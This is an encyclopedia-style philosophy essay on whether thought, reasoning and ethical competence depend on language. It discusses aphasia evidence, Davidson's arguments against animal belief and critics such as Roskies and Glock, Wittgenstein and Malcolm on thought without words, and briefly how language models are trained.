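# Whether reasoning, skilled action and ethical judgement depend on language

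## What does it mean for an ability to depend on language?

Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether a creature needs language in order to think. Plato took thought to be silent speech. Aristotle and the Stoics thought animals had a mental life but no reason or beliefs, and Descartes denied that animals without language have minds. John Locke treated language as a means of expressing speakers' existing thoughts, and David Hume held that animals behave so much like people that their behaviour must have similar mental causes. Ludwig's survey of the debate, *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, reports that the majority now sides with Locke and Hume. The best-known recent dissenter is Donald Davidson, who argued that only speakers have beliefs.

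Neurologists have since studied people who lost their language after a stroke, and psychologists have studied infants and apes. Language models raise the reverse question, since they produce fluent text but their other abilities remain in dispute. Much of this evidence is less decisive than it looks, because "thinking depends on language" can mean at least four things, and a patient whose case refutes one of them may not refute the other three.

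### The abilities in question

Ludwig uses "thought" to mean any psychological attitude whose content can be true or false, which Bertrand Russell called a "propositional attitude". A chess player can believe, hope or doubt that her king is safe. These are different attitudes with the same content. Because contents are true or false, they can support or contradict one another, which is why thoughts, unlike headaches, can be reasonable or unreasonable.

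Concepts are the parts that such contents share. The thought that the bishop is pinned and the thought that the bishop is lost both involve the concept of a bishop. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept. On a less demanding view, being able to sort bishops from knights is enough to have the concept of a bishop. Ludwig holds that to have the concept of red, a thinker must know that red is a colour and that no surface, seen from one position, has two colours at once. The more demanding the requirements, the more likely it is that only speakers meet them, so the choice of requirements settles much of the dispute about animals before anyone studies them.

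Rational abilities are the abilities to form beliefs, draw inferences and revise beliefs in the light of evidence. A creature can do this without reflecting on its reasons, and this distinction matters when reading older texts. Aristotle understood belief as the result of persuasion, by oneself or by others, so a creature that cannot be persuaded cannot have beliefs in his sense. Ludwig points out that animals could still have beliefs in the weaker modern sense.

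Practical abilities are knowing how to do things, acting for reasons, and planning. When someone steps on the brakes to stop the car, their reason consists of a desire to stop and a belief that the brakes will stop the car. Practical reason also has its own ways of going wrong. One of them, which can be described without mentioning words, is to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences will pay a penny for each swap and keep making the same three swaps forever.

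Ethical competence means reliably noticing what matters ethically in a situation, judging it for the right reasons and acting on that judgement. A nurse who has it notices that a patient is signing a consent form out of fear of the surgeon, judges that the signature therefore means little, and stops the procedure. Another nurse might fall short by noticing the fear and doing nothing, or by stopping the procedure only because she dislikes the surgeon.

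Linguistic mastery includes both grammar and the ability to use words correctly in new situations. Someone who learned "feed" from feeding cats will understand a request to feed the parking meter, although nobody taught her a rule that covers it. Williams (2021), in *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, draws on the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who called this projecting a word into further contexts, and compares a speaker to a jazz musician who makes something of a familiar chord progression. Grammar and vocabulary can also fail separately. Wilson (2025), in *Acquired Language Disorders*, describes patients with one form of dementia who lose words but keep strikingly good grammar, and others who know the words but cannot build or understand a sentence. A claim that someone has lost her language therefore needs to specify which abilities she has lost.

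### Four kinds of dependence

A stroke leaves a strong club chess player unable to speak. If the damage affects only her control of her tongue and larynx, she has a motor speech disorder. She has kept her language and can still read and write, so her chess can't test whether the ability depends on language. Aphasia, by contrast, is the loss of language itself through brain damage. Wilson notes that deaf signers can have it too, though they never relied on speech. In its most severe form, global aphasia, people can neither produce nor understand phrases and sentences. Ivanova (2019), in *Can we think without language?*, mentions that some people with global aphasia play chess in their spare time, so the example is realistic, though she gives no measure of how well they play. Suppose the player has global aphasia and is as strong as she was before the stroke. Does her chess depend on language?

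**Constitutive dependence** would mean that having language is part of what it is to have the ability, as having had a spouse is part of what it is to be a widow. If the ability required language at every moment, the chess player's moves after her stroke would not count as playing chess, however good they were, which is hard to believe. But a defender can say that having had language is enough, as the comparison with the widow suggests. Davidson's argument, in Ludwig's reconstruction, requires only that a believer is, has been or potentially could be in communication with others. The chess player has been, so she is not a counterexample to his argument. A counterexample would have to be a creature that thinks and could never have talked.

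**Vehicle dependence** is the claim that an ability works by means of sentences in the head. If the chess player chose her moves by thinking in sentences ("if I take, he takes back, and the rook falls"), she should have lost her chess when she lost the sentences. She can still play, so the claim is false in her case, though before the stroke she might well have sworn that it was true. Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, cites experiments by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who had people wear headphones and note what was in their minds whenever they heard a bleep. All the normal subjects reported some inner speech, on anything from 7% to 80% of the occasions. The samples were small, and such reports do not show that people were thinking by means of inner speech, which may have been a commentary on thinking done in some other way. Brain scans have the same weakness. *The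 Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* shows that an area can be active during a task that people are able to perform without it.

A claim of vehicle dependence is also a claim about a particular species. Carruthers thinks that people use the syntax of natural language to combine the outputs of specialised mental faculties, but he presents this as a fact about how human minds happen to work. Other creatures might do this by other means.

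**Developmental dependence** concerns how she acquired the ability. Somebody told her that bishops move diagonally, and later she read books on the openings. Her chess very probably depends on language in this sense, and her play after the stroke is irrelevant because she had learned the game decades earlier. Carruthers regards this kind of dependence as uncontroversial for concepts such as electron or DNA. Ivanova gives a less obvious case: speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without number words, make mistakes when asked to take as many sticks as there are balls. But "she learned chess through language" is a much weaker claim than "nobody could learn chess without it". A child who learned the game by watching would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

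**Evidential dependence** holds when, without language, others have no sufficient grounds for ascribing the ability. Others can still tell that the player is good at chess, because her moves are public and anyone can check them. Her exact thoughts are harder to establish. She might have given up the knight because she saw mate in four, or because the position resembled one she remembered. Before the stroke, a friend could have asked her. Now the friend would have to set up further positions and see what she does, which might not settle the question.

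This last kind of dependence is easily mistaken for the constitutive kind, and commentators disagree about whether Davidson made that mistake. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues, against the usual reading, that Davidson never meant to deny thought to creatures without language, and claimed only that nobody could ever confirm that they have it. Concluding that such creatures have no thoughts requires the further premise that thoughts are only what an interpreter could find. Carruthers holds that every argument for the conceptual necessity of language relies on some premise of that sort. He rejects it, holding that thoughts are real inner states with effects of their own, whether or not an observer can identify them, though he says he does not expect his brief remarks to convert his opponents.

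### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

All four kinds of dependence make language necessary, whether for having an ability, exercising it, acquiring it or being known to have it. It is a separate question whether language is sufficient, meaning that anyone who has language also has the ability. The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for example, held that language is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, by which he meant whatever sets humans apart from other animals on earth.

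Language can be sufficient for an ability in two ways. It might produce the ability, as learning the practice of promising makes a child able to promise, or it might occur only where the ability already exists. Ludwig argues for the second in the case of thought. Having a language means being able to talk to others and understand them, talking is a kind of action, and action requires beliefs and desires. It follows that every speaker is a thinker, even if language contributed nothing to the thinking. By this argument, a machine that writes fluently either thinks or doesn't have a language in Ludwig's sense, but the argument alone doesn't establish which. Defining linguistic mastery by the correct use of words, as above, leaves both possibilities open.

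Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when some people have one ability without the other and other people show the reverse. People who can reason without language are evidence that language is not necessary for reasoning, and those who have language but cannot reason are evidence that it is not sufficient. Each group also strengthens the evidence from the other. If patients only ever lost language and kept reasoning, a sceptic could reply that reasoning is just less vulnerable to injury. That reply fails if other people have the opposite pattern.

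*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* (2015) describes the usual examples of language and other cognition being impaired separately. They include people with aphasia, and children whose language develops poorly while the rest of their cognition is relatively normal. In the opposite cases, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, and a much-studied "linguistic savant" called Christopher have good language but impaired cognition. The paper also gives reasons for caution. Children with Williams syndrome begin to talk much later than others and their language develops differently, so calling it "good" overstates their ability. And abilities that are separate in an adult may have become separate during development, so evidence from adult patients can't settle whether one ability depends on the other to develop.

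Schizophrenia is a more contested candidate for the second half of the pair, impaired thought with intact language. On a common view, a patient who believes that he is Jesus Christ has a disturbance of thought, which his language merely expresses. *The linguistics of schizophrenia* opposes this view. If the disturbance lies partly in the language, schizophrenia is not an example of this dissociation.

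A single clear case of reasoning without language would refute the claim that reasoning always needs language. Cases in which a patient loses both are much weaker evidence for that claim because, as Wilson observes, brain damage often affects several networks at once. Researchers on aphasia still disagree, however, about which patients have lost enough language to provide a clear case.

### Three positions on animal thought

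The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock provides the standard classification of views on whether creatures that never had a language can think. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) distinguishes three views. Lingualism denies that animals without language have any thoughts. Mentalism holds that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because their senses supply them with different material. Glock defends an intermediate view, which he ascribes to common sense and to Wittgenstein, that animals can have thoughts of a simple kind.

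Carruthers discusses a case from the primatologist Frans de Waal in which a low-ranking male chimpanzee cultivates the second-ranking male for months, until the two together are strong enough to oust the leader. A mentalist will say that the low-ranking male planned a coup, much as a politician would. On the intermediate view, he may want the leader gone and expect his ally to help, but he has no opinions about the ethics of coups or the distant future. A lingualist has to explain the months of preparation without mentioning beliefs or intentions, which is hard to do, and Carruthers counts such cases as reasons to think lingualism false.

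Glock rejects Davidson's favourite argument, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, but he thinks the lingualists' other arguments help clarify how far thought requires language. He also concedes that even simple thoughts are awkward to ascribe to animals, because our vocabulary for thoughts has connections that go well beyond anything an animal does. All three positions concern whether language is necessary for thought, so someone could hold any of them and still deny that anything that produces words must be thinking.

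### Ordinary language philosophy

Part of the disagreement is about what "think" and "believe" mean, and ordinary language philosophers made a method of asking such questions. G. J. Warnock remarked that the label was more popular with their opponents. J. L. Austin, Gilbert Ryle and others practised the method at Oxford around and after the Second World War. Wittgenstein's later work at Cambridge is close to theirs, and Norman Malcolm and Stanley Cavell took up the approach in the United States.

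Austin described the method as examining "what we should say when". The philosopher describes a situation in detail, then asks what a competent speaker ought to say about it and why. In Austin's best-known example, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. He shot it by mistake if he took it for his own, and by accident if he aimed at his own but the animals moved as he fired. Most people apply this distinction easily without ever having thought about it, and it marks a real difference in what the man did. Philosophers who use the method hope that examining "believes", "knows how" and "means" will reveal similar distinctions.

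The standard complaint about appeals to ordinary language is that usage proves nothing about the world. People say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but it does not follow that dogs think. In *How to Use (Ordinary) Language Offensively*, Davies accepts this complaint against Malcolm, who argued that a philosopher who departs from ordinary usage is thereby wrong. Davies's counterexample is the word "torture", which United Nations and United States officials define differently. Neither side makes a mistake merely by departing from the other's usage. Davies prefers the method of Wittgenstein, who studied usage to catch people shifting unawares between one use of a word and another. Williams likewise stresses that Austin's "should" means "ought", so how people habitually speak does not settle how they should speak. On this more modest understanding, attention to ordinary language can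 clarify what someone is asking when she asks whether the dog believes anything, but answering her still requires observing the dog.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. Its developers first train it to predict text. They feed it a passage cut into words and fragments of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A program then adjusts all the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually came next would have been more probable. After trillions of such steps, the network can continue almost any text fluently, though nobody has programmed rules of grammar into it. The developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can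 check the result. So "it predicts the next word" fairly describes the first stage of training, but leaves open what a network must learn to predict well. Language models also learn in nearly the reverse order from children, who see, want and grasp things for a year or so before their first words. This makes language models poor evidence on whether thought needs language, but they are relevant to whether language is enough for thought.

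## Can a creature without language have beliefs?

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Donald Davidson (1917–2003) first argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs. Many readers were not persuaded, as he acknowledges in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), so he gave a different argument for the same conclusion in "Rational Animals" (1982).

Davidson calls a creature rational if it has any propositional attitudes, however confused or badly supported. By this standard, a one-week-old baby is no more rational than a snail, although the baby, unlike the snail, will probably become rational. Davidson claims that a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret what others say. He does not claim that thinking is silent talking, or that people can think only what they can say. He therefore argues for constitutive dependence but not vehicle dependence.

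### The dog and the oak tree

The standard example comes from Norman Malcolm, who thought that dogs have beliefs. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs straight at an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, and paws at the oak's trunk and barks into its branches. People watching say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm held that they might well be right, and that they have the sort of evidence such a claim needs.

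Davidson points out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time? In a person these would be different beliefs. A neighbour may believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and if asked, she can say that she doesn't know how old the oak is. Philosophers call reports of belief intensional, or opaque, because replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true report into a false one. Davidson uses opacity as a test of whether "thinks" ascribes a propositional attitude, and he can't see how anyone would apply the test to the dog.

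One way to avoid the difficulty is to say that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it, and to leave open how the dog conceives of the oak. Davidson answers that this only spares the speaker from choosing a description. The dog must still think of the oak in some way, and it is hard to say what way would suit a dog, or whether it could think of the oak as a tree.

Davidson's second argument for doubting this rests on what philosophers call the holism of belief. To think of something as a tree, one needs many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No fixed list is required, but someone with no beliefs of this kind would not be thinking about trees. The beliefs must also fit together logically, since a thought with quite different implications would be a different thought. Davidson says that any belief we attribute to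 the dog soon seems to require others that nobody knows how to test for.

Neither argument shows that the dog has no beliefs. An experimenter can often narrow down how an animal picks something out. If the oak stood in a tub, she could move it while the dog was indoors and see whether the dog went back to the tub or to the old spot. If the dog's behaviour never depended on a tree's age, she could also rule out that it thinks of the oak as "the oldest tree in sight". Plenty of indeterminacy would remain, but Davidson thinks that some remains for people too. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that, for Davidson, when several accounts of a person's beliefs make equally good sense of all her behaviour, no further fact makes one of them the correct one. She still has beliefs, so indeterminacy alone can't show that the dog has none, though it may show that the dog's beliefs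 are much coarser than the English sentences used to report them.

The dog may also have a small network of related beliefs. It might take the oak to be something that cats climb, that dogs can't climb, and that stands near the gate. These beliefs hardly amount to the concept of a tree, but they may be enough for the dog to have a belief about the thing it is barking at. Davidson could answer that the barking would fit many such networks equally well, so what the dog believes is still indeterminate.

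Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), finds a simpler gap in the argument. Thoughts and sentences may both have definite, finely described contents, but language is necessary for thought only if nothing else could have such contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking takes place in an inner code, which a creature might have without being able to speak or understand a word. Davidson more or less concedes the point, writing that these considerations suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

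He also concedes that people explain and predict what dogs and frogs do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that they have no practical alternative. But he denies that this success shows the ascriptions are true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. That person would be justified in thinking so, but wrong. Davidson knows better because he knows that people built the missile and that the desire and beliefs were theirs. This explanation is not available for the dog, since nobody designed it. Davidson accepts that animals differ from missiles, both in the range of their behaviour and in our lack of a better explanation for it. He says that to make his case he needs to identify something that is necessary for thought and that only language supplies.

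### The main argument

His candidate is the concept of belief. Roskies, who calls this the Master Argument, sets it out in steps:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Few people dispute the premise that propositional attitudes require beliefs, since nobody could hope that the cat went up the oak without believing a good deal about cats and oaks. They disagree about whether having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Malcolm thought that a dog could believe something without being aware that it believed it, and that only the awareness required language. Davidson holds that a creature can't have beliefs without the concept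 of belief, so both the belief and the awareness require language.

Davidson's argument rests on surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. A loud bang can startle a creature that had no beliefs about what was coming, but surprise, in Davidson's sense, includes noticing a contrast between one's earlier and present beliefs. One comes to think that the earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claims that nobody could have the many beliefs that any single belief requires without being open to such surprises. To think that a belief was false is to think that things are a certain way whatever one believed. The concept of belief therefore involves the concept of objective truth.

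Davidson's test case comes from Donald Weiss's reply to Malcolm. Arthur is a sort of superdog from another planet, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats an unfamiliar metal and finds that he still can't hammer it out. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complains that Weiss assumes his conclusion in the way he describes the case, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs.

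However, changing one's mind is different from noticing that one has changed it. A simple creature might expect a coin, find none and stop expecting one, without thinking about its own earlier expectation. Davidson himself says that surprise goes a step further, but he does not explain in "Rational Animals" why a creature that never took that step could not have beliefs.

The explanation has to come from the method of "Thought and Talk", which asks how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. Davidson calls this radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The interpreter can't conclude that the word has anything to do with rabbits unless she assumes that the speaker believes a rabbit is there. She therefore begins by assuming that his beliefs mostly match her own. If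 he later says "gavagai" as a cat runs by at dusk, she may do best to keep her translation and decide that he has made a mistake. For Davidson, the role of the concept of belief is to allow for such mistakes, or to "take up the slack between objective truth and the held true".

This method assumes that the nature of belief is whatever a successful interpreter would need it to be. Ellis finds no argument for this assumption in Davidson's work, but does not claim that it is false. Even if it is true, the dog may not need the concept of belief. An interpreter needs the concept to attribute mistakes to others, but it is much less clear that whoever makes the mistakes must have it too.

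Davidson's best answer is that a creature unable to think about its beliefs could not make mistakes, only behave in ways that turn out badly. Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, give the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp and which male wasps try to mate with. Murphy argues that the wasp has not made a mistake, because it would have to have been trying to do something that it failed to do, and it draws no distinction between mating and producing young. A man who took a plant for a woman, however, would have a false belief. This is a fair challenge to anyone who attributes a belief to an animal whenever it reacts to something. It is less persuasive about the dog, which would presumably leave the oak if it saw the cat in the maple. The dog's behaviour would then distinguish between finding the cat and finding the wrong tree, and it is not obvious that the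 dog must also think about its beliefs to be mistaken.

### What is a "concept of belief"?

Roskies objects that Davidson never settles what it means to have this concept. She considers several meanings and asks, for each, whether all believers have the concept in that sense and whether only speakers do.

The most demanding meaning comes from developmental psychology, where having the concept of belief includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and how they come by them. The standard test is the false-belief task. A child watches a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave. Someone moves the sweet to a basket, and the experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look when it returns. Most developmental psychologists think children don't reliably pass until they are about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it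 is hard to deny that they believe what they say. If these psychologists are right, having beliefs does not require the concept in this demanding sense.

Other psychologists suspect that the standard task is hard for irrelevant reasons, such as the amount of language in it. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) measured how long infants looked at a scene instead of asking them questions, and reported signs that 15-month-olds already keep track of false beliefs. Roskies argues that this would not help Davidson, because infants of that age have very little language. She accepts that the infants may only be tracking something simpler than belief, in which case the result would not count against him.

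At the other extreme, a creature might have the concept of belief merely by grasping that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson had in mind when he wrote about surprise, and she tests it against an experiment by Wynn (1992) on five-month-old infants. Wynn showed them a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, there were either two toys or, unexpectedly, only one. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Roskies takes this to show surprise more than a year before language develops. Researchers have had similar results with other primates, which never develop language.

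A follower of Davidson should deny that these infants are surprised in his sense. They expected two toys, saw one and kept looking, none of which requires the thought "I was wrong". Roskies answers that the infant must register the mismatch and trust what she sees over what she expected, and that doing so is essentially recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world. That standard seems too low, because a weather program would meet it by comparing its forecast with a thermometer reading and keeping the reading.

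But this reply weakens Davidson's argument from surprise. He introduced surprise as something observers might detect in Arthur, who can't speak. If no behaviour short of speech could count as surprise, then surprise gives no independent support to the claim that thought needs language. Davidson may have seen this problem. Couto notes that Davidson seems to drop surprise in later papers and argue directly from the concept of belief.

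Between these extremes, having the concept might mean ascribing mental states to others. Low-ranking chimpanzees go for food near a dominant male only when he can't see the food, which suggests that they keep track of what he sees. (Roskies refers to rhesus monkeys, but the experiment she cites was on chimpanzees.) Ascribing beliefs is harder than ascribing seeing or wanting. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals ascribe beliefs, and that doing so may require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must ascribe beliefs to others before it can have its own, and she points out that a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them.

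| What "concept of belief" might mean | Do all believers have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how people come to have false beliefs | No, if children under four lack it | No, if infants of fifteen months have it |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No, if infants' longer looking shows it |
| Ascribing some mental states to others | Perhaps | No, if chimpanzees do it |
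| Ascribing beliefs to others | Davidson gives no argument that they do | Perhaps |

Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument equivocates on "concept of belief". Readers take the phrase in a weak sense when Davidson claims that every believer has the concept, and in a strong sense when he claims that only speakers have it. Each claim then looks true, but because the senses differ, the two claims don't imply that only speakers have beliefs.

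Davidson can answer that he means the same thing throughout, namely the idea that a belief can be correct or incorrect, and that this idea is missing from the table. Having the idea takes more than registering a mismatch. A child could have it and still fail the puppet test, which also requires her to work out what the puppet has and hasn't seen. A two-year-old who protests when her father calls the dog a cat seems to have some grasp of the idea already.

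In *Awareness of belief*, Butterfill asks how closely the concept of belief is tied to the idea of truth. Tom thinks that it isn't raining, and he is aware that Molly thinks it is. Could he be aware of both beliefs and yet be unable to understand that one of them is false? Davidson would say no. If Davidson is wrong, a creature could know that others believe differently without having the idea of objective truth, so we could not infer that it has this idea from its having the concept of belief.

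This reading of Davidson removes the equivocation, but he must still show that every believer has the idea of correctness and that only speakers can acquire it. The argument from surprise was his best attempt to show the first.

### Triangulation

It is easier to show that speakers have the idea of a shared world than that language is the only way to get it. Two people can disagree about whether the cat is in the oak only if they are thinking of the same cat and the same tree, and each takes the other to be doing so. They therefore have the idea of a shared world about which one of them may be wrong. Davidson's argument also requires that this idea can't be acquired without language, but he admits that he does not know how to show this and offers an analogy instead.

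Davidson suggests that two creatures responding to the same object, and to each other, are like the two ends of a surveyor's base line. From one spot, a surveyor can tell the direction of a tower but not its distance. If she also takes a bearing from a second spot, she can calculate the distance from the two angles and the length of the line between the spots, a method called triangulation. In this analogy, language is the line between the two creatures, and it lets them place the object in a world that does not depend on either of them.

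In "The Second Person" (1992) and other later essays, Davidson also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. A child says "dog" when a dog comes into the room. The causes of her saying it include the dog, the light reflected from its coat, the pattern on her retinas, and whoever opened the door. Her mother responds to the same scene and to the child's noises, encouraging "dog" for dogs and discouraging it for cats. The dog is a cause of both their responses, whereas the pattern on the child's retinas affects only the child. Davidson holds that without a second person there would be no grounds for picking out one cause as the thing the child means.

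The more important use of triangulation in the dispute about animals is to explain how anyone gets the idea of error. Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream at lions and learn to respond to each other's screams as they would to a lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can see the lion and can see that the response is wrong. A lone monkey might die from the same error, but on Davidson's view it could never have thought that it was making a mistake.

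Roskies objects that the monkeys in this story don't talk, so acting together seems to do everything Davidson wanted language to do. She also argues that triangulation can't explain the idea of an objective world, because a creature must take its partner to be part of the outside world before it can use the partner as a second point of view. Ludwig similarly argues in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation gives minimal help with the problem Davidson wanted it to solve.

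Davidson's answer to the complaint about order is that a child comes to think about herself, other people and their common surroundings all at once, rather than starting with her own experiences and working outwards to objects and then to other people. Before she can think about any of these, she only has to react to her mother, which she can do without any conception of her.

He has more trouble explaining why it must be language. Vervet monkeys are a real case to compare with Murphy's. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, adults appear to correct them, and the young ones improve. Couto discusses the suggestion, taken up by the philosopher David Beisecker among others, that this is a primitive awareness of error. If so, the vervets would be distinguishing true from false in practice without any concept of truth or belief. If that is possible, it is hard to see why the concept of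 belief should have the special importance Davidson gave it.

Davidson replies that correcting a creature's behaviour does not in itself teach the creature that the behaviour is incorrect. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, because neither the tub nor the trainee acquires a concept from it. Couto adds that watching the vervets can't settle whether the adults have recognised a mistake or the whole troop is merely adjusting its behaviour. Researchers also dispute whether the adults are correcting the young at all.

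This argument is more convincing as a case against beliefs in vervets than as an account of how children come to have them. By Davidson's own account, the relations between a teacher, a learner and the things around them are at first all causal, and a child's first lessons are corrections much like the vervets'. At some point she understands that calling the cat "dog" was wrong, and not merely that her mother didn't like it. Correction must be able to lead to that understanding in the right sort of learner, or no child would reach it, so Davidson needs to explain what words contribute that a long history of correction without words could not. He recognised the difficulty, and argued in "The Emergence of Thought" that we have no vocabulary for describing the stages between an infant without thoughts and a child who has them.

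### Fewer beliefs or none?

Near the end of "Thought and Talk", Davidson remarks that he has offered "not an argument, but a proposal, and a proposal we need not accept". Couto relies on remarks like this to read Davidson as doubting only that anyone could confirm the existence of animal thought. Other passages count against this reading and show that Davidson, though modest about his arguments, was firm in concluding that thought requires language. "Rational Animals" ends with the claim that only communicators are rational. In a note to that essay, Davidson recalls having lectured at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think" and repeats that only creatures with language can. He adds that he sees no reason to treat creatures without thought or language less kindly than others.

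Even so, Davidson's arguments come closer to supporting the weaker claim that Couto finds in him. Davidson asked how anyone could discover, without speech, that a creature believed there was a largest prime number, or that it was making certain noises to get someone to stop smoking and meant that person to recognise this. Nobody knows how to begin finding out such things. But these examples don't show that beliefs about where the cat is are equally hard to discover. Roskies compares evidence for belief to a rash that may indicate Lyme disease. The rash is evidence even though some people with the disease don't have one and some people with a rash don't have the disease. Sensible behaviour that others can predict may likewise be evidence of belief without being proof.

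Davidson rested his case on an argument about the concept of belief, and treated his points about the oak tree and the network of beliefs as preliminaries. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock rejects the main argument but finds more to learn from the preliminaries. He argues that they leave room for simple thoughts, even if we approach thought from the outside, as Davidson and Wittgenstein did, by asking what an observer could have grounds to ascribe.

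Glock seems to be right. The dog may well believe that the cat is up there, where "there" is roughly the place it is barking at. It does not believe that the cat is in a deciduous tree, and there may be no answer to whether it takes the thing in front of it for a tree or only for a place where cats go. These are severe limits on what the dog can believe, but they don't show that it has no beliefs. To show that, Davidson needs the claim that every believer has the concept of belief, which is the claim he did least to support. His followers can still reserve the word "belief" for creatures that can recognise their own errors, but that would be a proposal about how to use the word. Judging it would require looking at what people are doing when they say that a dog believes, expects or hopes for something.

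## What did the ordinary language philosophers say about thought without words?

People readily say that a dog believes its master is at the door. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks whether the dog could also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. He evidently thinks it couldn't, but instead of explaining why, he asks what the dog is unable to do and how he does it himself.

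Suppose it is Monday and the master is due home on Wednesday. The dog can lie by the door and whine, but it would do the same if it expected him on Tuesday, or at any moment. If it runs to the door on Wednesday, that shows only what it expects on Wednesday. His wife can tell a neighbour on Monday that he will be back on Wednesday and order fish for that evening, and she will be surprised if he walks in a day early. She can do this because she has learned to count days and name them. She doesn't also need to perform a special mental act that the dog tries and fails to perform, which is probably why Wittgenstein leaves "How do I do it?" unanswered.

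His other example is hope. He can easily imagine an angry, frightened or happy animal, but not a hopeful one, and he says that only those who have mastered a language can hope. He compares hope to a feature of handwriting. A creature that doesn't write has neither neat nor untidy handwriting, and similarly a dog is neither hopeful nor in despair. His next remarks, on grief, help to explain this. Someone could feel a violent pain for one second, but it sounds odd to say that she felt deep grief for one second, because "grief" describes a pattern that recurs in a person's life. Hope may need a similar background. For example, a woman who hopes that her son will recover asks the doctors about his chances, makes plans and cancels them, and tries not to count on it.

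Still, many owners would say that a dog staring at a plate hopes for a scrap, and the comparison with handwriting doesn't show they are wrong. Nobody doubts that handwriting requires writing, but people disagree about whether hope requires language. The example of the day after tomorrow is stronger because it is clear what the dog can't do in that case.

### The argument from expression

The Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker, in *Human Beings*, turns the example into a general argument:

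1. It makes sense to say that a creature thinks something only if the creature could express that thought in its behaviour.
2. Without language, behaviour can express only a narrow range of thoughts, mostly about what the creature perceives, wants or is looking for.
3. So it makes sense to ascribe only thoughts in that narrow range to a creature without language.

The argument requires only that people could have revealed their thoughts, so it allows for the many thoughts they never reveal.

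Hacker accepts that animals know their young, know the way to waterholes and remember where salt is. In his view, they can also think that something is so and be wrong, and they sometimes notice and correct the error. Davidson would reject this, because he held that only a creature with the concept of belief can be mistaken. On this point, Hacker denies only that animals can think of something *as* true or false. He also thinks that they can remember where something happened but not when, and that a squirrel burying nuts is preparing for the winter without planning for it.

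These limits can be tested. A bird that dug up its buried worms within a few hours, but ignored them after several days, when they would have rotted, would show some sensitivity to when it had buried them. Hacker could reply that the bird needs only a sense of how stale the worms are by now. Deciding between these descriptions requires knowing what it takes for a thought to be about the past, which was Bennett's subject.

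### Thinking and having the thought

Malcolm thought that philosophers who deny thought to animals have confused thinking with putting thoughts into words. His paper "Thoughtless Brutes" distinguishes between thinking that something is so and having the thought that it is so. People naturally say that the dog at the oak thinks the cat is up there, but not that it has the thought that the cat is up there. Malcolm's explanation is that the second statement would imply that the dog has framed a proposition.

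The distinction applies to people too. Someone going downstairs in the dark may put her foot down too hard because she thinks there is one more step, even if the thought never crossed her mind. If people often think without having thoughts in this sense, the fact that a dog never has them is no reason to deny that it thinks.

Malcolm goes further in a later essay, which Österman quotes at length in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*. Malcolm says that when people say a cat watching a mouse hole believes a mouse may come out, they are only placing what the cat is doing in the larger pattern of cats hunting mice. In his view, the belief is this behaviour in these circumstances, "not a source of the behavior". Similarly, a baby who reaches for a bottle believes that it contains milk only in the sense that he reaches for it and would reject chalk water.

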